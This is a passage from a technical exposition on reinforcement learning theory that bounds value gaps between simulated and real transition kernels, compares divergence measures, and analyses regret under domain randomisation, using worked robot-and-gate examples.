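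The identity also holds with visits from $Q$ and the value function from $P$. The robot then spends longer at the gate (0.5263) but has less value to lose there ($10-8.901$), and the product is again 4.164. An engineer who has a simulator for $P$ and some real runs in $Q$ can use this version to divide the gap among states and actions, and so find which part of the simulator to repair. The identity is not needed to estimate the size of the gap, because the real runs already give an estimate of $V_Q(\pi)$.

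The one-step errors can be positive or negative. If one hinge is stiffer in $Q$ and another is looser, their contributions can cancel. The bounds below use only the size of each error, so they don't account for cancellation.

### From kernels to visits to value

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value is the average reward under the visitation distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$, so the gap equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum(d_P^{\pi}-d_Q^{\pi})\,r$. The sum is largest when the reward is 1 wherever $d_P^\pi$ exceeds $d_Q^\pi$ and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total variation. Hence

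$$|V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)|\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}(d_P^{\pi},d_Q^{\pi})}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side equals the largest gap that any reward function in this range could produce. The reward in the gate example produces this gap, because the robot earns 1 in the state that it reaches sooner at the easy gate. The bound is $0.4164\times10=4.164$, which equals the actual gap.

The next step goes from kernels to visits. Subtract the balance equation for $d_Q^\pi$ from the one for $d_P^\pi$. The starting terms cancel, and what remains is

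$$d_P^{\pi}(s')-d_Q^{\pi}(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_P^{\pi}(s,a)\,[P-Q](s'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\big(d_P^{\pi}-d_Q^{\pi}\big)(s,a)\,Q(s'|s,a)$$

Take half the sum of absolute values on both sides. The first term contributes at most $\gamma$ times the average kernel TV. The second contributes at most $\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(d_P^\pi,d_Q^\pi)$, because two distributions that pass through the same kernel cannot end up further apart than they began. Collecting the visitation terms on the left gives

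$$\mathrm{TV}(d_P^{\pi},d_Q^{\pi})\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_P^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),Q(\cdot|s,a))\big]$$

and the two steps together give the simulation lemma:

$$|V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_P^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P(\cdot|s,a),Q(\cdot|s,a))\big]$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a robot that goes off course may stay off course, and the other because it may lose reward at every later step.

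The bound depends heavily on which environment is used for the expectation. With visits at the easy gate, the bound for constant pushing is $90\times0.1099\times0.8=7.91$, nearly twice the true gap. With visits at the hard gate, where the robot pushes for much longer, it is 37.9, even though no value can exceed 10. Both bounds are valid, so anyone who can estimate both can use the smaller.

Several versions of this bound have been published. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) takes the expectation over the states and actions visited in the learned model and has twice the constant derived here. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) first bounds the gap by the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories, then splits that distance into errors at each time step. A common simplification replaces the expectation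 with $\varepsilon$, the largest total variation distance between the transition kernels over all states and actions, which gives the bound $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still uses this uniform form.

Bounding the difference in visits by the difference in kernels is useful even without a reward. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, train a policy to explore a class of environments before anyone has chosen a task. To bound how much the states that one policy visits can differ across the class, they prove that the visitation TV is at most $T$ times the expected kernel TV for undiscounted runs of $T$ steps, so $T$ replaces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

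### How fast two runs can drift apart

At a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. If the kernels differ by at most 0.01 in TV at every entry, the uniform lemma gives a bound of 99. At 0.05 the bound is 495, which exceeds the largest possible value because the lemma adds up the errors from every step. If each step can add 0.05 to the TV between the two state distributions, the total passes 1 after 20 steps and keeps growing, even though TV cannot exceed 1.

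Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap, the probability that the two state distributions share. For distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, the overlap is $\sum_x\min(\mu(x),\nu(x))$, which equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$. It starts at 1 because both runs start from the same distribution. At every step, the two kernels agree on at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability, so at least that fraction of the overlap remains. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $t=20$, the TV is at most about 0.64, whereas adding $\varepsilon$ at each step gives a bound of 1.

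The expected rewards at step $t$ can differ by at most the TV at that step, which is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Weighting by $\gamma^t$ and summing gives

$$|V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Largest kernel TV | Uniform linear bound, $\gamma=0.99$ | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

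The linear bound is the first-order Taylor expansion of the tight bound around $\varepsilon=0$, so the two nearly agree when $\varepsilon$ is very small. For $\varepsilon$ above $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.0101 here, the linear bound exceeds the largest possible value and is therefore uninformative. At that threshold, the tight bound is exactly half the largest possible value. The correction also applies to runs of fixed length. Over 100 undiscounted steps with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the linear bound is 247.5 and the tight bound is 80.1.

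No bound that depends only on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ can improve on this, because a two-state example attains it. A robot on a raised walkway earns 1 per step. In $P$ it stays there forever, so its value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. In $Q$ it falls to the ground with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and earns nothing from then on. This reduces the effective discount factor to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$, so its value is $1/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value in $Q$ is about half the value in $P$.

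The same example shows how much of the looseness comes from replacing the expectation with a maximum. When $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot in $Q$ spends a 0.5025 share of its discounted time on the walkway, and the kernels are the same once it is on the ground. The visit-weighted lemma with $Q$'s visits gives $9900\times0.01\times0.5025=49.7$, the exact gap. With $P$'s visits, it gives 99 because the robot never leaves the walkway. Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr as showing that bounds of this type are structurally tight. On this example, that is correct for the visit-weighted form with $Q$'s visits, but Lobel and Parr showed the opposite for the uniform linear form.

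### Hard cases for each divergence

Five pairs of kernels show how the measures differ. All use a discount factor of 0.9, so no gap in value can exceed 10. In the third pair, the gate opens easily in both environments but swings the robot to the left of a path in one and to the right in the other. Both sides earn the same reward. In the fourth, a push opens the gate once in a thousand tries in one environment and never in the other. The columns for expected TV and KL use the visits from the environment named first and take their arguments in the order the environments are named.

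| Policy and pair of kernels | True gap | From the largest kernel TV (tight form) | From the expected kernel TV | From the expected root of KL | From the visitation TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push: easy or hard gate | 4.16 | 8.78 | 7.91 | 9.27 | 4.16 |
| Walk round: easy or hard gate | 0 | 8.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push: lands left or right | 0 | 8.90 | 8.90 | infinite | 8.90 |
| Push: opens 1 in 1,000 or never | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 | infinite | 0.089 |
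| Walkway: never slips or slips 1 in 100 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.9 | 6.38 | 0.826 |

A change in the dynamics does not affect a policy's value if the policy never reaches the states where the change occurs. For example, a robot that walks round the fence never touches the hinge, so changing the hinge does not change its value. The largest TV distance between the kernels is still 0.8, and even Lobel and Parr's formula turns that into a bound of 8.78. Any measure weighted by the policy's visits gives the correct answer, zero. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) gives a simulation lemma that requires the kernels to be close only for the policy under evaluation, so its guarantee does not carry over to a different policy.

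**Differences that do not change the value.** Every column fails in this case. The two landing spots never coincide, so the visitation distributions hardly overlap, yet $e(s,a)$ is zero because both spots have the same value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the screen badly but gets every policy's value right. The visitation TV fails here because it covers all rewards at once, which is also its strength. Those rewards include one that is given only on the left of the path, for which the gap really would be 8.90.

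Total variation (TV) works well when a rare slip puts the robot in a state it can't leave. The large bound at high discount factors is justified here, because a one-in-a-hundred event can ruin a long run. But you can't tell from a small average error whether the robot recovers. If a ladder let the robot return to the walkway one step after each slip, the kernel TV at the walkway would still be 0.01, but the value gap would shrink to about 0.09.

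In the fourth pair, KL is infinite, as it was for the rusted gate, although the values differ by less than 0.1. In the opposite order, KL is only 0.001, but Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, and the resulting bound on the gap is 2.01, more than 20 times too large. For the walkway, the same square root gives a bound of 0.071 on a TV of 0.01. Two deterministic simulators that differ by a millimetre also have infinite KL. Dann and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

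The bound also depends on where the square root is taken. Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *DADIFF*, take the root at each state and action and then average, as in the table. Dann and colleagues average first, which gives a bound that follows from the other by Jensen's inequality and is easier to connect to a training loss. For constant pushing at the easy gate, averaging first raises the bound from 9.27 to 28.0, because the robot spends most of its time in a state where the kernels agree. Using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL does not help. It is infinite whenever KL is, and for a push at the easy gate against the hard one, the inequality $\mathrm{TV}\le\frac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$ gives 1.33, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

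The visitation TV is hard to use, although it looks best in the table, because measuring it requires running the policy in both environments, and anyone who can do that can compare the returns directly. It is mainly useful as a step in proofs or when the reward is still unknown. The expected kernel TV requires less, since one can generate the visits in a simulator and needs real data only for the transitions from the visited states and actions.

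### When nearby states have similar values

The Wasserstein distance stays small when a foot slides a centimetre too far, but it bounds the value gap only if a centimetre can't matter much. The condition is that $v_Q$ is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance. Since moving probability over an average distance $W$ then changes the expected value by at most $L\,W$, the identity gives

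$$|V_P(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_P^{\pi}}\big[W(P(\cdot|s,a),Q(\cdot|s,a))\big]$$

If the value changes by at most 2 per metre and the next states under the two dynamics differ by one centimetre at every step, the bound at $\gamma=0.9$ is $9\times2\times0.01=0.18$. If the next states never coincide exactly, the total variation distance is 1 at every step and the simulation lemma gives a bound of 90.

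One way to obtain $L$ is to assume that the rewards and dynamics are smooth. Suppose that the expected reward under the policy changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, and that two robots one unit apart have next-state distributions at most $L_P$ apart in Wasserstein distance. Then $L\le L_r+\gamma L_P L$, so $L\le L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$ as long as $\gamma L_P<1$. This condition holds easily for a system that damps disturbances, such as a ball rolling in a bowl, but may fail for one that amplifies them, such as a pole balanced on its end. If it fails, this argument gives no finite constant.

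Damping also keeps errors in the visitation distribution from growing without limit. Mutti and colleagues prove that when $L_P<1$, the Wasserstein distance between visitation distributions over $T$ steps is at most $(1-L_P^T)/(1-L_P)$ times the largest distance between the kernels. For $L_P=0.9$, this factor stays below 10 for any $T$.

Cliffs cause trouble. On the walkway, put the ground 10 centimetres from the robot's path. A slip of one in a hundred is a Wasserstein distance of only a millimetre, but $v_Q$ falls from 9.17 to 0 over those 10 centimetres, so $L$ is 91.7 per metre. The product still gives the exact gap of 0.826. If the drop is one centimetre from the path, $W$ falls by a factor of ten and $L$ rises by the same factor. A small Wasserstein distance is therefore reassuring only together with a limit on how abruptly the value can change, and contacts, edges and joint limits are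 where robots tend to lack one. (Dann and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for the average of $v_Q$ over next states, but their proof needs it for $v_Q$ itself. Averaging can smooth over a cliff, so the stated condition is too weak.)

A value-aware distance measures only the part of the mismatch that changes the value, $|e(s,a)|$. It is zero for the left and right landing spots, whereas even the Wasserstein distance equals the full distance between them. Dann and colleagues describe an earlier method, Value-Aware Model Learning, as one that weights prediction errors by how steeply the value changes, so that a model of limited capacity is accurate where it matters for the current policy. However, $e(s,a)$ depends on the reward, the policy and the value function in one of the environments, so a simulator can have zero value-aware error for one policy and a large error for another. The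 landing spot would also affect the value if a later task sent the robot to a charger on the left of the path.

### The average moves with the policy

The visit-weighted bounds all have a practical weakness, because they take the expectation over one policy's visits and training changes the policy. Training moves the policy towards states and actions whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose an engineer simulates an easy gate when the real one is hard. If the robot pushes in only one step out of a hundred and otherwise walks round, its policy is worth 7.847 in the simulator and 7.813 in reality, so the simulator looks accurate. But pushing looks better than walking in the simulator, so training makes the robot push more. By the time it always pushes, the gap between the two values has grown from 0.034 to 4.164, although neither kernel has changed.

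In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) measured a related problem in programs that train their policy on transitions from a learned model. They used MBPO, an established algorithm that fits its model to the data from all earlier policies. At intervals they computed the model's prediction error on samples from all those policies and, separately, on 1,000 fresh samples from the current one. In simulated running and hopping tasks, the error was clearly higher for the current policy than overall. Training the model to convergence on the stored data did not remove the gap, so too little training was not the only cause.

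Wang and colleagues' bound on the gap contains the model's error under the current policy's visitation distribution, plus terms that grow with the distance between the current policy and the older ones that supplied the data. Taken literally, the bound implies using only data from the current policy, but one policy collects too few samples to fit a model. They instead weight each older policy by the inverse of its distance from the current one, measured by the total variation distance between their action choices, and report better sample efficiency and final performance. They leave out the distance between visitation distributions, which also appears in the bound, because they consider it too hard to estimate from limited data.

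One can also discourage the policy from going where the kernels differ. Chen, Satheesh and colleagues have plenty of data from a source environment and a little from the target. They train a generative model on the target data and use it to score how far each source transition departs from the target dynamics. They then either subtract that score from the reward or discard the transitions with the highest scores. Because their bound uses source visits, the penalty changes as the policy changes. A robot trained this way would learn that pushing the simulated gate is unreliable, but it might also avoid harmless mismatches like the left and right landing spots.

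### Training the simulator against an adversarial policy

Dann and colleagues respond by changing what the simulator has to achieve. Instead of asking it to predict well on average, they look for the simulator with the smallest worst-case gap over all policies of interest:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_Q(\pi)-V_{\hat P}(\pi)\big|$$

Here $Q$ is the real environment and $\hat P$ is the learned simulator. One player chooses a policy that exposes the simulator's errors, and the other adjusts the simulator. The policy is the adversary in this setup, whereas in robust reinforcement learning the adversary usually disturbs the environment to defeat the policy.

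The maximum over policies is too expensive to compute directly, so Dann and colleagues bound it through one-step errors on a set of real data. Let $\kappa$ be a number such that no policy of interest visits any state and action more than $\kappa$ times as often as the data do. Using visitation shares that sum to one, the bound is

$$\max_\pi|V_Q(\pi)-V_{\hat P}(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma L\kappa}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[W(Q(\cdot|s,a),\hat P(\cdot|s,a))\big]$$

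(They define visits without the factor $1-\gamma$, so their $\kappa$ includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ and is never below it.) The constant $\kappa$ measures how much the guarantee weakens because the final policy isn't known in advance. Pushing takes up 0.22% of the discounted time in data from the robot that pushes the hard gate once in a hundred steps. A robot that always pushes spends 52.6% of its discounted time pushing, about 240 times as much, so $\kappa$ is about 240. If the data contain no pushes, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

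The data must therefore come from the policies with the largest value gaps. To find them, Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP", which has the real dynamics but uses the simulator's one-step Wasserstein error as its reward, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn to seek out errors. They prove that the worst value gap is at most $\gamma L$ times the best return in this MDP. They call the result a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. A policy can collect a large error reward without producing any value gap, as it would by pushing the gate that swings left in reality and right in the simulator. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, so the policy that maximizes error may not be the one with the largest value gap.

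The resulting algorithm repeatedly samples real transitions, trains a critic (a network trained to distinguish real next states from simulated ones), adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference the critic detects, and directs the next round of sampling to regions where that difference is large. Dann and colleagues prove that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in a regularised version of this game. The proof requires both players to follow no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a payoff that is convex in the simulated kernel. A neural network's predictions are not a convex function of its parameters. Dann and colleagues raise this objection to likelihood training, but it also applies to their own networks.

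They also analyse a version that trains the simulator by maximum likelihood, the standard method, against a sequence of adversarial policies. Its guarantee is flawed because the bound contains the whole likelihood loss, which includes the randomness of the real environment as well as the simulator's error. For a gate that opens with probability 0.5 and a robot that always pushes, the bound for a perfect simulator is 22.6 at $\gamma=0.9$, although its gap is zero and no gap can exceed 10. Subtracting the entropy of the real transitions, a term that appears in the proof but is later dropped, would fix this.

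Dann and colleagues rest their case against likelihood on a further result about rates. Suppose an opponent draws a coin in every round, usually with heads probability 1/4 and occasionally 3/4. Maximum likelihood learns the mean of these probabilities, while the TV loss is smallest at their median, 1/4. Over $T$ rounds, the likelihood learner's average excess TV loss shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for a learner that minimises TV directly. They acknowledge that likelihood does not have this slower rate when there is a single unknown coin. A real environment has one fixed kernel, and the adversary can change only which part of it the robot visits. The slower rate should therefore arise mainly when the simulator is so simple that it uses one number for several different things, such as a single friction coefficient for two floors.

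In five simulated control tasks, the initial data under-represented regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits. The adversarial method reduced prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 relative to maximum likelihood. Its average error was lower in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 on the pendulum, which Dann and colleagues interpret as the model shifting capacity to the regions that matter. The maximum likelihood baseline was trained only on the biased initial data, whereas the adversarial method could sample the difficult regions, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the new objective from the benefit of better data.

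A second experiment tested how useful the learned models were for training policies. Each method had a million steps in the "real" environment, itself a standard physics simulator, to learn a model, and a new policy then trained only in that model. Policies trained in the adversarial method's models came close to the best achievable return in all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, a pendulum and a reaching arm. Policies trained in the models of a baseline, which gathered data by pursuing reward and fitted its model by maximum likelihood, failed in three of the four. This comparison is fairer because both methods collected their own data, but they still differed in both data collection and training loss, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

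The adversary's strength needs to be chosen carefully. On the hopping task, limiting the weight of any adversarial sample to 3 gave an error of 0.077 in the sensitive regions. Raising the limit to 10 gave 0.119, with much more variation between runs, and maximum likelihood gave 0.140. The method also requires running an adversarial policy in the real environment while the simulator is still learning, which is impossible for an engineer who trains on a mixture because they cannot access the deployment environment. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting existing data in such cases, but they did not test this.

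## From the training mixture to the deployment environment

A robot trained on equal numbers of easy and hard gates may later encounter a hinge of medium stiffness, a district where most hinges are stiff, or one particular gate from the training set. The medium hinge has a new transition kernel, and bounding the loss there requires knowing something about that kernel. The other two cases change only the proportions of the training gates, with the single gate as the extreme case, so the engineer can compute the loss from simulator runs.

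### A kernel outside the mixture

The value of a policy in a mixture is the average reward under the mixture's visitation distribution $d_w=\sum_i w_i d_i$, divided by $1-\gamma$. The bound that links a value gap to two visitation distributions therefore carries over to a mixture and a new kernel $Q$, again for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V_w(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)|\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}(d_w,d_Q)}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(d_i,d_Q)$$

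The second step is the triangle inequality. Both steps also hold for history-dependent policies, because the value depends only on the shares of time.

The second step can lose a great deal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a steady reward for being through the gate, the robot that always pushes spends 0.1099 of its time at the gate when the gate is easy and 0.5263 when it is hard, which averages to 0.318 in the equal mixture. A single gate that opens with probability 0.238 per push gives the same share. The table lists the TV distance between visitation distributions for this gate and three others.

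| Chance that a push succeeds in deployment | TV from the easy gate | TV from the hard gate | TV from the mixture | Weighted average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.344 | 0.136 | 0.208 |
| 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.416 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 0 (rusted shut) | 0.890 | 0.474 | 0.682 | 0.682 |

At the gate that opens with probability 0.238, the mixture predicts the robot's value exactly, because the easy gate's prediction is 2.08 too high and the hard gate's is 2.08 too low. At the rusted gate both predictions are too high, so the errors don't cancel, and the mixture's error is as large as the weighted average of the components' errors.

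A mixture is not always closer to the deployment environment $Q$ than its components are. For example, if pushes in $Q$ succeed half the time, its transition kernel is the average of the two gates' transition kernels, yet performance on the easy gate alone predicts performance in $Q$ better than performance on the mixture does.

Comparing transition kernels instead of state visitation distributions loosens the bound further. For a memoryless policy, applying the simulation lemma to each component gives the bound $\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{d_i}[\mathrm{TV}(P_i,Q)]$. At the gate where the true gap is zero, this bound is 6.55.

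The match at 0.238 also depends on the policy. A robot that chooses between pushing and walking round with equal probability at each step earns 7.73 in the mixture but 7.42 at that gate.

### The same environments in new proportions

Now suppose that deployment draws from the training environments with weights $u$ instead of $w$. The change in value is

$$V_u(\pi)-V_w(\pi)=\sum_i(u_i-w_i)\,V_{P_i}(\pi)$$

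The environments that gain weight gain $\mathrm{TV}(u,w)$ in total, and the others lose the same amount. In the worst case, all of it moves from the environment where the policy does best to the one where it does worst:

$$|V_u(\pi)-V_w(\pi)|\le\mathrm{TV}(u,w)\,\Big(\max_i V_{P_i}(\pi)-\min_i V_{P_i}(\pi)\Big)$$

A second bound uses the variance of the values. The differences $u_i-w_i$ sum to zero, so one can subtract the mean $V_w(\pi)$ from every value without changing the sum. Writing each term as $\frac{u_i-w_i}{\sqrt{w_i}}\cdot\sqrt{w_i}\,(V_{P_i}(\pi)-V_w(\pi))$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

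$$|V_u(\pi)-V_w(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(u,w)\;\mathrm{Var}_w\big(V_{P_i}(\pi)\big)}$$

We can check both bounds on the priced gate. Each try there gives a reward of −0.2, opening the gate gives 1, leaving gives 0.3, and there is no discounting. With equal weights on A (where tries succeed with probability 0.9) and B (0.1), the best memoryless policy tries with probability 0.533 at each step and otherwise leaves. It earns 0.542 in A and 0.167 in B, an average of 0.354. If the policy is deployed only in B, the TV distance from the training mixture is 0.5 and the spread is 0.375, so the first bound is 0.1875. The second bound is also 0.1875, because the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the standard deviation of the values is 0.1875. Both bounds equal the actual loss. This always happens with two environments, since weight can only move from one to the other.

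With more environments, either bound can be tighter. Consider 100 equally likely environments and a policy whose value is 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. If the weights of half the environments rise by a fifth and the rest fall by a fifth, TV is 0.1 and the first bound is 0.1. The root of chi-squared is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the second bound is 0.02, while the true change is 0.002. The first bound can be tighter when a rare environment becomes common. If one environment goes from a weight of 0.001 to 0.1 and the others shrink in proportion, the root of chi-squared is 3.13. For values with a spread of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the second bound is then 0.63 and the first is 0.099. If an environment had no weight in training but has some in deployment, chi-squared is infinite. The first bound remains usable if the engineer also runs the policy in that environment.

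These bounds require no field data, only a limit on how far the mixture weights can move. If an engineer believes that between 30% and 70% of the gates are stiff, the total variation distance is at most 0.2, so the policy at the priced gate can lose at most 0.075.

Sometimes one can treat a new kernel as a change of weights plus a remainder:

$$V_w(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)=[V_w(\pi)-V_u(\pi)]+[V_u(\pi)-V_Q(\pi)]$$

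for any weights $u$. For the pushing robot with the steady reward, a gate that opens half the time gives the same visits as a mixture with 17% hard gates. The remainder is then zero, and the move from 50% to 17% accounts for the whole gap of 1.36.

### Regret and the policy nobody has trained

Let $\pi_w$ be the best policy for the mixture and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the deployment environment $Q$. The earlier split of regret carries over, with the mixture in place of a single training kernel:

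$$V_Q(\pi^*)-V_Q(\pi_w)=[V_Q(\pi^*)-V_w(\pi^*)]+[V_w(\pi^*)-V_w(\pi_w)]+[V_w(\pi_w)-V_Q(\pi_w)]$$

As before, the middle bracket cannot be positive if training could have chosen $\pi^*$, so deployment regret is at most the sum of the two outer brackets, which are same-policy gaps for $\pi^*$ and $\pi_w$. Training could have chosen $\pi^*$ if $Q$ is a single MDP and training searched all memoryless policies, but a small neural network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.

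| Bracket | Deployment in A | Deployment in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the best policy for deployment | 0.889 | 0 |
| Its disadvantage in the mixture | −0.466 | −0.054 |
| Gap of the trained policy | −0.188 | 0.188 |
| Regret | 0.236 | 0.133 |

In this table for the priced gate, the trained policy's return is higher in A than its training average and lower in B, yet its regret is larger in A. The best policy in A is to keep trying, which earns 0.778 there and −0.111 in the mixture. Most of the regret in A comes from what that policy would have gained, which the trained policy's returns don't show.

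For this reason, the engineer can't measure the first bracket during training. Finding $\pi^*$ requires solving $Q$, and an engineer who could do that would deploy $\pi^*$. Without $Q$, the engineer has to bound the gap for every policy that might be $\pi^*$.

For a change in weights, this means the largest spread that any policy has across the training environments. At the priced gate, always trying has the largest spread among memoryless policies, 1.778, half of which is the 0.889 in the table. For a new kernel, we have to use the largest TV distance between kernels instead. At the steady-reward gate that opens with probability 0.238, Lobel and Parr's tight form gives an average of 7.05 over the two components. Applying it to both policies gives 14.1, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 10.

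An upper bound on $V_Q(\pi^*)$ from another source may give a tighter bound on regret. If a delivery robot can't complete more than 40 trips a day and the trained policy completes 37, its regret is at most 3 trips a day, whatever the kernels are.

### Deployment in one of the training environments

Suppose the deployment environment is one of the training environments, but nobody knows which one. Chen and colleagues bound the regret without examining the trained policy, assuming only that some policy does reasonably well in every environment.

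Write $R_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_{P_i}(\pi')-V_{P_i}(\pi)$ for the regret in environment $i$, which is never negative. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy with $R_i(\hat\pi)\le C$ for every $i$. The best achievable values do not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average regret. Hence

$$w_k R_k(\pi_w)\le\sum_i w_i R_i(\pi_w)\le\sum_i w_i R_i(\hat\pi)\le C$$

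and dividing by $w_k$ gives $R_k(\pi_w)\le C/w_k$. Chen and colleagues state the result for $M$ equally likely environments, where it becomes $MC$. Nobody has to compute $\hat\pi$, but it must belong to the class of policies over which training optimises. If training stops short of the best mixture value by $\eta$, the bound becomes $(C+\eta)/w_k$, so an environment with a weight of 1% magnifies the training error a hundredfold.

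At the priced gate, the memoryless policy with the smallest worst-case regret tries with probability 0.630. Its regret is 0.189 in both environments, so $C=0.189$. The next table shows the optimal policy for the mixture as B becomes rarer.

| Weight of B | Chance of trying under the best memoryless policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Bound $C/w_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.533 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.378 |
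| 10% | 0.926 | 0.039 | 0.724 | 1.89 |
| 3% | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 6.30 |

Once the weight of B falls below about 3.9%, the optimal policy never gives up, and it loses as much in B as any memoryless policy can. More training time won't change this, because the optimiser has already found the exact optimum for the weighted average. A change in policy raises that average whenever the gain in the other environments, times their weight, exceeds the loss in B, times the weight of B.

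The largest possible regret in B is 1.3, so the bound becomes vacuous when the weight of B falls below $0.189/1.3$, about 15%. But the factor $1/w_k$ cannot be improved in general. Suppose a cautious action loses 0.01 in every environment, and a bold one loses nothing except in an environment of weight 0.01, where it loses 1. Both have an average regret of 0.01, so a very small change can make the bold action the only optimal one. Its regret in the rare environment is then 1, which equals $C/w_k$.

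The same argument covers partial shifts. If the mixture weights change from $w$ to $u$, the average regret is at most $C\max_i(u_i/w_i)$, so doubling the share of a rare environment at most doubles the bound. If $Q$ only resembles environment $k$, the bound also includes two gaps, each the difference between one policy's performance under $P_k$ and under $Q$. One of these gaps involves the same unknown policy as before.

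The guarantee is also empty when no policy does well everywhere. For example, a robot may face two doors that lock behind it, with all the reward behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in the other. Every policy loses at least half the reward in at least one environment. Chen and colleagues rule out such traps by assuming that some policy can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. They show that regret can otherwise grow in proportion to episode length. When the robot can recover from its mistakes, a policy with memory may achieve a smaller $C$ than any memoryless policy.

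### When the parameters are continuous

If an engineer draws friction from a continuous range, every exact value has probability zero, so $C/w_k$ is infinite. Chen and colleagues replace the weight $w_k$ with the probability $\nu_\varepsilon$ of drawing an environment within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. They assume that the trained policy's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in that neighbourhood, and give the bound $C/\nu_\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$.

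That assumption is too weak. Suppose a parameter is uniform between 0 and 1, and a roadside box holds a prize only when the parameter is exactly 0.5. Walking past is worth 0.5 in every environment. Opening the box is worth 1 where the prize is and 0.4 elsewhere, so always opening it has a regret of at most 0.1. The optimal policy for the mixture walks past, because the prize has probability zero. Its value is the same everywhere, so $L=0$, and a neighbourhood covering the whole range has probability 1. The lemma would therefore limit its regret to 0.1, but its regret is 0.5 in the environment with the prize. The proof wrongly uses the best value in the real environment in place of the best value in each sampled environment. The argument works if the best achievable value also changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the bound then becomes $C/\nu_\varepsilon+2L\varepsilon$.

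Even the repaired bound weakens rapidly as the number of parameters grows. With one uniform parameter on a unit range, a neighbourhood reaching 0.1 to either side has probability 0.2, and the first term is $5C$. With 95 independent parameters, the number Peng and colleagues varied, the probability that all of them fall that close is about $4\times10^{-67}$. A useful guarantee is possible only if the value hardly depends on most of the parameters, so they can be left out of the distance. Wider randomisation makes the real environment more likely to lie inside the training range, but also spreads the probability more thinly around that environment.

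### How far the averaged kernel misstates the mixture

Federated learning has produced bounds of another kind, which summarise the differences among the training environments in one constant. Jin and colleagues define

$$\kappa_1=\max_{s,\pi}\sum_{s'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|P_i^\pi(s'|s)-\bar P^\pi(s'|s)\big|$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the transition rule between states in environment $i$ under policy $\pi$, and $\bar P^\pi$ is the average of these rules. Their Lemma 2 says that, from every starting state, the average of a policy's values over the environments differs from its value under the averaged kernel by at most $\gamma\kappa_1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a memoryless policy. It concerns the loss from training on the wrong kind of mixture, before deployment adds any mismatch. By the same split as for regret, a policy that is optimal for the averaged kernel falls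 short of the best memoryless policy in the mixture by at most twice this bound.

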